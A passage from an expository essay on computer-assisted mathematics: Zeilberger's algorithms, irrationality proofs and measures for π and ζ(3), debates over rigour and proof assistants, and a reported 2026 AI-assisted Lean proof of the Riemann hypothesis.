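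The same machinery can also help with the limits themselves. Marc Chamberland and Armin Straub had conjectured that if one takes the shortest recurrence for the sum of the dth powers of C(n,k), where d is at least 3, and starts it again from 0 and 1, the ratio of the new sequence to the old one tends to ζ(2)/(d+1). For the sum of cubes, the recurrence given earlier continues 0, 1 with 4, 208/9 and 1280/9. Dividing by the sums 10, 56 and 346 gives 0.4, 0.4127 and 0.4110, and ζ(2)/4 is 0.4112…. Dougherty-Bliss and Zeilberger proved a weaker form for every d, in which the recurrence need not be the shortest, and gave numerical evidence for the full conjecture for d from 3 to 9.

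Straub and Zudilin had inserted a variable t into the sums of powers, so that each term of the sequence became a rational function of t instead of a number. In their 2022 paper *Exploring General Apéry Limits via the Zudilin-Straub t-transform*, Dougherty-Bliss and Zeilberger did the same to general sums of binomial coefficients. This gave them a practically unlimited supply of limits, but proofs of irrationality remained very rare.

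### Searching families of integrals

Shortly after Apéry's announcement, Frits Beukers, then a 24-year-old doctoral student, found a much simpler version of the proof. He started from the triple integral

I(n) = ∫∫∫ [x(1−x)y(1−y)z(1−z)/(1−z+xyz)]^n dx dy dz/(1−z+xyz),

with x, y and z running from 0 to 1. It always equals a rational multiple of ζ(3) plus a rational number, and simple estimates show how fast it shrinks. Many readers liked this version because it avoided recurrences. Zeilberger and his co-authors brought the recurrences back, because a computer can find them automatically when someone changes the integral.

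In *Automatic Discovery of Irrationality Proofs and Irrationality Measures*, Zeilberger and Zudilin (2019) started with a family of integrals and looked at which constants came out, whereas the usual approach is to choose a famous constant and look for an integral. The Almkvist–Zeilberger algorithm, a counterpart of creative telescoping for integrals, supplies the recurrence for each integral. The computer then calculates the fractions and measures δ numerically.

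Their test case was log 2, with the integral of [x(1−x)/(1+x)]^n/(1+x) from 0 to 1. At n = 50 the measured δ was 0.333. Its lowest value between n = 990 and n = 1,000 was 0.282, still well above zero. This was strong evidence that a proof existed. To find the proof, the computer derived the exact growth rates from the recurrence, as in Apéry's case, and these gave a limit of 0.276 for δ. The one step left was to prove that multiplying by L(n) always clears the denominators. The computer could check this up to n = 1,000, but a general proof might need human help. This "divisibility lemma" is easy for log 2 but can be hard for other constants.

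The first large search covered the integrals of 1/(a + bx + cx²) from 0 to 1, with a, b and c between 1 and 10 and no common factor. The computer proved 89 of the 841 candidates irrational. General theorems already implied that all 89 were irrational, though without explicit bounds on their irrationality measures. A second search produced 43 more proofs, which Zeilberger and Zudilin thought were probably contained in earlier work by Vladislav Salikhov and his students.

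They were proudest of a theorem obtained by generalising Salikhov's proof for log 2 and log 3: for every positive integer a, the numbers 1, log(a/(a+1)) and log((a+1)/(a+2)) are linearly independent. This means that no combination of them with whole-number coefficients is zero unless all the coefficients are. Masayoshi Hata had proved this for a ≥ 53, and Vladimir Lysov had extended it to a ≥ 32, whereas the computer's proof covered every a. Varying the parameters of a known proof could therefore yield a new theorem that interested number theorists, although the long lists of individual constants mostly did not interest them.

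In 2021 Dougherty-Bliss and colleagues altered Beukers's own integrals, by inserting fractional powers of x, 1−x, y and 1−y into the double integral for ζ(2). Most random choices gave a negative δ. A systematic search still found several hundred with a positive one, many of them apparently equivalent. Two constants C and C′ count as equivalent if C′ = (a+bC)/(c+dC) for some integers a, b, c and d, since a proof for one then settles the other. Sorted by the denominator of the fractional powers, the results were:

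| Denominator | Constants that Maple identified, up to equivalence | Constants it could not identify |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | log 2 | 0 |
| 3 | π√3 | 0 |
| 4 | √2 | 0 |
| 5 | √5 | 0 |
| 6 | √3 and 2^(2/3) | 2 |
| 7 | roots of two cubic equations | 6 |

The identifications are conjectures based on many matching digits. Most of the identified constants were already known to be irrational, in the case of √2 since antiquity. The program Mathematica expressed the two unidentified constants with denominator 6 through the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. A similar search around the integral for ζ(3) left twelve unidentified constants. Any of the unidentified constants might be a number not previously known to be irrational, but the proofs were only sketches until someone supplied the divisibility lemmas. Dougherty-Bliss and colleagues compared their approach to combinatorial chemistry,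 in which chemists make many compounds, most of them useless, and keep the few good ones.

The article was a birthday present for Zudilin and ended by challenging him to prove the exact values that Maple had guessed for many infinite series. Creative telescoping could not do this directly, because it needs a free parameter such as n, and these series contained only specific numbers. Dougherty-Bliss and colleagues reported on the article's web page that Zudilin had met the challenge by August 2021, and Jean-Paul Allouche independently made a similar comment in 2022. In his reply, *The birthday boy problem*, Zudilin (2021) called the search strategy powerful but objected that many of the irrational numbers had no explicit identification. Without one, he wrote, the numbers hardly appeal to human number theorists. This seriously limits the search, since a computer can generate new constants far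 more easily than anyone can find a reason to be interested in them.

### The irrationality measure of π

π needs no new proof of irrationality, but its irrationality measure was unknown, and lowering the upper bound had become what Zeilberger and Zudilin (2019), in *The Irrationality Measure of Pi is at most 7.103205334137*, called a "competitive sport". Salikhov had held the record since 2008 with 7.6063. His proof uses integrals of the function

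x^(3n) (x⁴ + 6x² + 25)^(3n) / (25 − x²)^(5n+1)

between two complex numbers. Each integral equals u + vπ with u and v rational. Zeilberger and Zudilin used a computer to explore what happens when the exponents change. Replacing 3n, 3n and 5n+1 by 2n, 2n and 3n+1 gave the better bound of 7.1032. After clearing denominators, the coefficient of π grows like e^(11.614n) and the integral shrinks like e^(−1.903n), and the bound is 1 + 11.614/1.903. The computer's exploration pointed the way, but people wrote the final proof.

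In September 2026, Bai (2026) lowered this bound by only 0.0013 in *The irrationality measure of π is at most 7.101862832357*, with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The proof uses the exponents 1857n, 1857n and 2785n+1, whose ratio barely differs from 2:3. Later that month, Niedbala Giraudin (2026), in *A closed-form law for the Salikhov–Zeilberger–Zudilin–Bai family*, found a single formula that reproduces all three bounds. After an extensive numerical search, he conjectured that Bai's is the best the method can give.

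A larger improvement required different integrals. Moor and Rieck (2026), in *A family of integrals for π with the symmetry z↦2/z*, lowered the bound to 6.0446 with a function that is unchanged by replacing z with 2/z. An AI agent under human supervision did most of the work of finding it. For n = 1, their integral is a multiple of π − 355/113, so it recovers an approximation that the Chinese astronomer Zu Chongzhi knew in the fifth century.

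In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the irrationality measure of π is exactly 2, as Cook (2026), in *Irrationality exponent of π*, reported. It was among hundreds of solutions to open problems that, according to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, OpenAI released on a single day. Since 2 is the smallest possible value, the result supersedes all the upper bounds:

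| Year | Author | Measure of π |
|---|---|---|
| 1953 | Mahler | at most 42 |
| 1974 | Mignotte | at most 20 |
| 1982 | Chudnovsky | at most 19.8899 |
| 1993 | Hata | at most 8.0160 |
| 2008 | Salikhov | at most 7.6063 |
| 2019 | Zeilberger and Zudilin | at most 7.1032 |
| 2026 | Bai | at most 7.1018 |
| 2026 | Moor and Rieck | at most 6.0446 |
| 2026 | OpenAI | exactly 2 |

The measure applies only to large enough denominators, and a bound on it doesn't determine how large they must be. Moor and Rieck also proved an explicit version, |π − a/b| > 1/b^6.0455, for every fraction a/b with b at least 2.

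Varying the parameters of an existing proof also remained useful for ζ(3). *A new upper bound for the irrationality exponent of zeta(3)* (2026) applied Georges Rhin and Carlo Viola's 2001 method with new parameters, with help from Anthropic's Claude.

### Identities and integer sequences

Zeilberger also deconstructed his own work. *Deconstructing the Zeilberger algorithm* (2004) uses creative telescoping to search for new identities. Normally, a user enters one sum and gets back its recurrence, which yields a closed formula if it links only two successive values. One can therefore leave parameters in the summand and search for values that make the recurrence this short. Zeilberger's programs rediscovered the classical closed formulas this way, and many of the "strange" ones that Gosper and others had found.

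In 2009 Zeilberger took ideas from a human-written article on difference equations (recurrences) and taught a computer to find relatives of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number x by 3x + 1 eventually leads from any positive whole number to the cycle 4, 2, 1. The computer looked for other rules whose sequences seemed to end in a few fixed patterns, conjectured what those patterns were, and then proved the conjectures, producing 144 results.

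Some relatives of the Collatz conjecture are easy to prove. One concerns the rule that halves even numbers and adds 1 to odd ones. An even number shrinks in one step, and an odd number x greater than 1 becomes (x+1)/2 after two steps, which is smaller than x. Every sequence therefore eventually reaches the cycle 2, 1. This argument fails for the Collatz rule, because an odd x becomes (3x+1)/2 after two steps, which is larger than x.

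## How certain a machine-found theorem must be, 1993 to 2026

Zeilberger's searches for irrational constants often ended with strong numerical evidence and an unproved lemma. Long before, in *Theorems for a Price*, Zeilberger (1993) had predicted that complete certainty would come to require more computing than it was worth, and that mathematicians would accept a high probability of truth instead. He called this *semi-rigorous* mathematics.

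Zeilberger imagined that each theorem would carry a price, the estimated cost of a complete proof. If statement A costs p and statement B costs q, then anything that follows from both costs p + q. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. He imagined an abstract from about the year 2100 reporting that the conjecture is true with probability above 0.99999 and that settling it completely would cost $10 billion. He thought mathematicians would eventually stop tracking the prices and give up rigour altogether.

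### The cost of certainty

Zeilberger's worked example was the search for a WZ certificate. The slow part is solving a system of linear equations whose coefficients contain n and perhaps other parameters. A computer can solve the system much faster with a specific number in place of n. The system usually has more equations than unknowns, so a solution is unlikely to exist by accident. If solutions exist for several values of n, the identity is almost certainly true.

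The sum of the squares of C(n,k) makes a small example. The claim that it equals C(2n,n) leads to three equations for the two unknown coefficients in the polynomial α + βk. At n = 1 they are

−3β = −6, −4α = 24, 4α + 4β = −16.

The first two equations give β = 2 and α = −6, and these values also satisfy the third. But one value of n is not enough, because the false claim that each sum is three times the one before leads to the same equations at n = 1, since the sums for n = 1 and n = 2 are 2 and 6. At n = 2, the false claim's equations contradict each other.

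Algebra limits such accidents. If the system has no solution for general n, it can have one for at most d particular values of n, where d is the degree of a polynomial and can be bounded in advance. Someone who picks n at random from a million numbers therefore has at most d chances in a million of being fooled. Testing d + 1 different values would prove that a general solution exists, but it would take more computation.

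For these identities, "probability" therefore has a definite meaning. In 1993 nobody could reduce Goldbach's conjecture to a certificate of this kind, and without one it is unclear what 0.99999 would measure. Zeilberger speculated that certificates would turn up in other parts of mathematics. He saw a vague resemblance to the "transparent proofs" that computer scientists had recently introduced, in which reading a few randomly chosen places exposes an error with high probability. Transparent proofs save the reader work, but somebody must first find the whole proof, and Zeilberger wanted to avoid that work.

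George Andrews, an expert on partitions who had written a paper with Zeilberger and Ekhad, objected in print in 1994. He was grateful for the WZ method, which had helped his own work, but he saw no evidence in it that rigour was disappearing. To change his mind, Zeilberger would have to produce identities that a computer had discovered, that mattered to mathematics outside the study of identities, and that were too complicated for Zeilberger's algorithm to prove. Andrews also feared that talk of the end of rigorous proof would help reformers who wanted schools to teach less proof.

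Zeilberger had already conceded much of the last condition by writing in his article that the algorithm succeeded on every "natural" identity then known, and that only artificial examples required too much computation. His forecast therefore depended on natural identities that were not yet known. The identity that Ahlgren and Ono later needed for Beukers's conjecture did matter elsewhere, but Ekhad proved it in seconds. The unfinished irrationality proofs don't meet the condition either, because they usually lack an idea for the general lemma, and nobody can predict how much it would cost to find one.

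### A proof too large to read

A conjecture that Andrews himself made in about 1983, independently of David Robbins, came closer to Zeilberger's picture. It concerns totally symmetric plane partitions, or TSPPs. A plane partition is a pile of unit cubes pushed into the corner of a room, with no gaps. It is totally symmetric if exchanging any two of the three axes leaves the pile unchanged. A set of positions that these exchanges carry into one another is called an orbit, and a totally symmetric pile contains either all of an orbit or none of it.

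In a 2 × 2 × 2 box there are four orbits: the corner cube, the three cubes next to it, the three beyond those, and the cube in the opposite corner. A pile has to fill them in this order, so there are five piles, with 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 orbits. Writing q^m for a pile with m orbits and adding up gives 1 + q + q² + q³ + q⁴. The q-TSPP conjecture says that for an n × n × n box this polynomial is the product of

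(1 − q^(i+j+k−1)) / (1 − q^(i+j+k−2))

over all whole numbers i ≤ j ≤ k from 1 to n. For n = 2 the four factors collapse to (1 − q⁵)/(1 − q), which is the polynomial above. John Stembridge proved the case q = 1, which counts the piles without regard to orbits, in 1995.

Soichi Okada had reduced the conjecture to a statement about determinants: for every n, the determinant of an n × n table of known entries a(i,j) equals a known product b(n). A computer can work out such a determinant for any particular n, but not directly for all n at once. Christoph Koutschan, Manuel Kauers and Zeilberger looked for multipliers c(n,1), …, c(n,n) with three properties:

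1. The last multiplier, c(n,n), is 1.
2. For every row i above the last, the sum of c(n,j)a(i,j) over j is 0.
3. For the last row, the sum of c(n,j)a(n,j) over j is b(n)/b(n−1).

For the table with rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), the multipliers are −1/2 and 1. The first row gives −1 + 1 = 0. The second gives −1/2 + 3 = 5/2, which is the full determinant, 5, divided by 2, the determinant of the 1 × 1 table in the upper left corner. By linear algebra, the last row always gives this ratio of determinants when the first two properties hold and the smaller determinant is not zero. The formula for each n then follows from the third property and the formula for n − 1.

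They computed the multipliers for many small n and fitted recurrences to them. The fit alone proved nothing, but the recurrences and their starting values define a function c(n,j) for all n and j. Creative telescoping can prove that this function has the three properties, and that proof is valid even though the function was found by guessing.

In 2008 the three published the plan as a proof that lacked only a finite amount of routine calculation. This was close to a theorem with a stated price for the computing needed to prove it. By 2010 they had found better methods that made the calculation affordable, and had completed the proof. Its certificates take up several gigabytes, so a computer can check them but no person could read them. The case supports Zeilberger's view that certainty can be very expensive, but the three did not settle for probability, even though their conjecture was already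 well supported.

### The dispute over Lean and Coq

A *proof assistant* such as Lean or Coq offers a different kind of certainty. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed logical rules. Zeilberger has attacked this use of computers for years in the short essays on his website, which had reached number 193 by December 2025 according to his index, *Opinions of Doron Zeilberger*. (Some of them are April Fools' jokes, but not the ones discussed here.)

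In *Opinion 184*, Zeilberger (2022) compared translating known proofs into formal ones to speaking Pig Latin, which is no fun after the first few times. He thought the people who did it were wasting their talent. He also objected that proof assistants perpetuate the "Greek" tradition of deducing theorems from axioms. In his view, computers are naturally suited to the algorithmic mathematics of ancient Babylon, China and India because they run algorithms, and computer algebra systems like Maple continue that tradition. Undergraduate courses taught with Lean alarmed him even more. He did accept formal logic for verifying software, and he appreciated the first large formal proofs because they had silenced people who distrusted computers.

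He had made a similar attack in 2009, in *Opinion 94*. In *Feedback to Opinion 94*, Rob Arthan denied that formal proof was running into diminishing returns and predicted that progress would accelerate. Arthan was right. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, mentions that a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean had just appeared. The same month, the blog Computational Complexity (2026) remarked that people no longer need to write Lean code themselves. This weakens the complaint about wasted talent, though formalizing a known proof still adds no new theorem.

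Zeilberger's quarrel with the logician Jeremy Avigad was partly a misunderstanding. In *Varieties of mathematical understanding*, Avigad (2022) examined how computers challenge current views of what it means to understand mathematics, and reported that many in the mathematical "elite" look down on experimental mathematics. Zeilberger (2022), in *Opinion 182*, took this for Avigad's own view and called him a "human supremacist". Avigad replied in *Jeremy Avigad's response to Opinion 182* that he had described a common attitude to explore it, and that he was "wholeheartedly in favor of the use of computers in mathematics". He had thought his essay defended computation, and a referee had complained that it misrepresented the other side.

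Zeilberger and Avigad disagree about what mathematics is for. Zeilberger says its goal is knowledge. He expects that people will soon understand only the most trivial parts of it, and will be lucky if they can "meta-understand" the rest by grasping the algorithms that produce it. Avigad compares mathematics to architecture, where a building should keep people warm and safe but also be a pleasant place to live. In *Mathematics and the formal turn* (2023), he adds that mathematics has always been about finding abstractions that help people think efficiently and communicate precisely. In *Mathematical Understanding* (2026), he says that we ultimately look to mathematics for understanding, not only for true statements.

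Avigad's and Zeilberger's views differ less in practice. Readers of the proof of the q-TSPP conjecture gain no insight into any particular line of the certificates, but they can understand why the method works and try it on other determinants. Avigad could value this as understanding, and Zeilberger would call it meta-understanding.

### Apéry's theorem in Coq

*A Formal Proof of the Irrationality of ζ(3)* (Mahboubi and Sibut-Pinote, 2021) describes how the computer algebra system Maple computed the recurrences for Apéry's two sequences by creative telescoping, and how the proof assistant Coq then verified them. Mahboubi and Sibut-Pinote did not have to trust Maple's search, but they had to add several things to its output.

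The first was a set of conditions on when each recurrence holds. Computer algebra cancels denominators without asking whether they are zero. For example, one can try to derive Pascal's rule from two formulas for neighbouring binomial coefficients:

C(n+1,k+1) = (n+1)/(n−k) · C(n,k+1) and C(n,k+1) = (n−k)/(k+1) · C(n,k).

Substituting the formulas into C(n+1,k+1) − C(n,k+1) − C(n,k) and cancelling n−k leaves zero. But at k = n the first formula divides by zero, so the calculation doesn't prove Pascal's rule there, although the rule still holds because it reduces to 1 = 0 + 1. Mahboubi and Sibut-Pinote added the conditions by hand and handled the exceptional terms by trial and error.

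Maple also returned a recurrence of order four for the numerators, which links five successive values, whereas Apéry's links three. They used four initial values to show that the numerators satisfy Apéry's recurrence too. The proof also needs a bound on L(n), the least common multiple of 1 to n. They proved that L(n) grows no faster than a constant times 3^n, a simpler result than the prime number theorem. Clearing denominators then multiplies by a factor of at most 27 per step, instead of the roughly 20.1 that the prime number theorem gives. Since 27 × 0.0294 ≈ 0.79 is still below 1, Apéry's argument goes through.

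None of this revealed an error in Apéry's theorem or in Maple's recurrences, but the formal statement of the theorem was wrong. Someone had typed "=" for "==", so the formal theorem stated only that the sequence of partial sums 1, 1 + 1/8, … is not literally a constant sequence, which is trivially true and has nothing to do with irrationality. The mistake was already in the code published with an earlier report, and nobody noticed it until the authors revised their 2021 article. Luckily, their proof also established the correct statement. People still have to check that a formal statement is the one they meant, because a proof assistant checks only that the proof fits the statement.

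Lean users had not settled whether ordinary computer algebra could provide a proof. In an online discussion of a proposed rule about artificially generated mathematical text, Chow asked whether decades of computer-assisted proofs, including Ekhad's, would stop counting as proofs until a proof assistant had certified them. Meiburg thought that a system like Mathematica could still provide a proof under the rule (Meiburg and Chow, 2025).

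### The Riemann hypothesis

In *Opinion 196*, written in June, Zeilberger (2026) expected mathematics to follow chess and Go. Machines would do all the non-trivial work, perhaps fifty human "grandmasters" would remain professionals, and everyone else would prove theorems for fun. He hoped the machines would also be wiser than people and drop the obsession with certainty. Deep results would only be known to hold with probability 1 − ε, where ε is a small positive number. He regretted that mathematicians were using Lean and Coq to continue their old agenda, and language models to produce more human-style theorems.

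Five months later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI system, Claude. The hypothesis is that every non-real solution of ζ(s) = 0 has real part 1/2, and it has important consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. Yates (2026) reports in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean and also covers the more general version of the hypothesis. The Lean community certified it within a day, according to McBurnett (2026) in *After the heroes*.

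Alpöge published a four-page note with the code, but no proof in ordinary mathematical language. His attempt at one came to more than 250,000 pages. Romero (2026) quotes him in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* as calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and leading advocate of Lean, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

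Zeilberger appears to have published no Opinion on the proof by early December. The proof fits his expectation that machines would take over difficult mathematics, but not his expectation that deep results would remain merely probable. He can reply that the result is not deep, since he holds that anything a person or machine can fully prove is trivial for that reason. But by that definition, no proof could count against his second expectation.

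In *Opinion 189* (2024), Zeilberger supported the definition by citing a theorem, which he attributed to Kurt Gödel, that most short, meaningful statements have very long proofs. He could not give a reference when asked. The logician Matthias Baaz later traced it to a result about statements of the form "no proof of length n leads to a contradiction", whose shortest proofs grow much faster than the statements themselves. These statements are very special, and the Riemann hypothesis is not one of them. The result does not show that most of the questions mathematicians care about are out of reach.

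De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, attack the proof from the opposite direction. They argue that for most of history, nobody could prove a new theorem without grasping the ideas that make it true, and a reader could work through the proof and be convinced without trusting anyone. Such proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes, and the usual defence is that they could be turned into formal proofs. Many people therefore regard formal proof as the ideal. De Toffoli and Duede propose instead that a proof must be intelligible, shareable and a source of human understanding, and they say that the AI proofs are none of these.

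Their objection gives no reason to doubt that the Riemann hypothesis is true. The formalization of Apéry's theorem in Coq showed that a formal statement needs careful checking, but here the statement takes only a few lines, and many people can read it. As a complaint about understanding, the objection is consistent with Buzzard's remark, though it may not last. The mathematician Terence Tao had already urged his colleagues to give less credit for proving a theorem first and more for "proof digestion", which includes explaining a result and eventually finding the right proof of it.

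De Toffoli had also criticised Zeilberger's forecasts in 2024. He replied that she was right about tomorrow, but he hoped to be right about the day after. Neither treats formal proof as the goal of mathematics. He would give up some certainty to get more results, while she and Duede would not accept certainty in place of understanding.

### Two kinds of machine research

Zeilberger's programs and the Riemann proof divide the work between people and machines in different ways:

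| | WZ proofs | q-TSPP | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplied the idea | People chose the class of sums and the ansatz | People chose the determinant and the conditions; the computer found the recurrences | Alpöge and Claude, which "far outpaced" him near the end |
| What people can read | The method and usually the certificate | The method, but not the certificates | The statement, but not yet the proof |
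| What others can reuse | The program, for any sum in the class | The plan, for other determinants | The theorem |
| What guarantees the result | Algebra that anyone can repeat | Algebra that a computer can repeat | Lean's check of every step |

Zeilberger was publishing an unreadable proof long before language models could do mathematics, but the lack of a short account of the method is new. A mathematician who learns creative telescoping can apply it to a sum that its inventors never saw. The 17 million lines may well contain methods of similar value, but a person or program must extract them first. However, Claude did not need a person to define a class of problems and prove that a certificate would always exist, which is why it could prove a theorem far outside what Zeilberger's programs could attempt.

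### The forecasts

Zeilberger's short-term forecasts were too optimistic. In 1998 he predicted that within ten years programs would learn to get from four computed cases of Selberg's integral to a proof for every r. More than twenty years later, his own irrationality searches still relied on people for the general lemmas. He also expected that within a few years much research would consist of teaching ideas to computers, and that a successor to his enumeration program would beat the human experts. Combinatorial Exploration partly achieved this, but only in 2022, and people still supplied its strategies.

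His long-range forecasts erred in the other direction. In 1993 he thought it quite likely that the Riemann hypothesis would be considered trivial in two hundred years. In March 1999 he guessed that computers would need mathematicians for roughly another fifty years, but the following month he said that he had predicted full automation mainly for dramatic effect and cared more about how people should do research now. In *Opinion 149*, Zeilberger (2016) again estimated fifty years, "but perhaps much sooner". The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came ten years later. It still involved a mathematician, but "perhaps much sooner" was a better forecast than fifty years.

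Zeilberger was also wrong about how computers would come to prove major theorems. In 1999 he told his colleagues that their only hope of seeing the Riemann hypothesis proved in their lifetimes was to transcribe human mathematics into Maple, Mathematica or a more advanced successor. A language model proved it within his lifetime, writing in one of the logic-based systems that he had called a step in the wrong direction.
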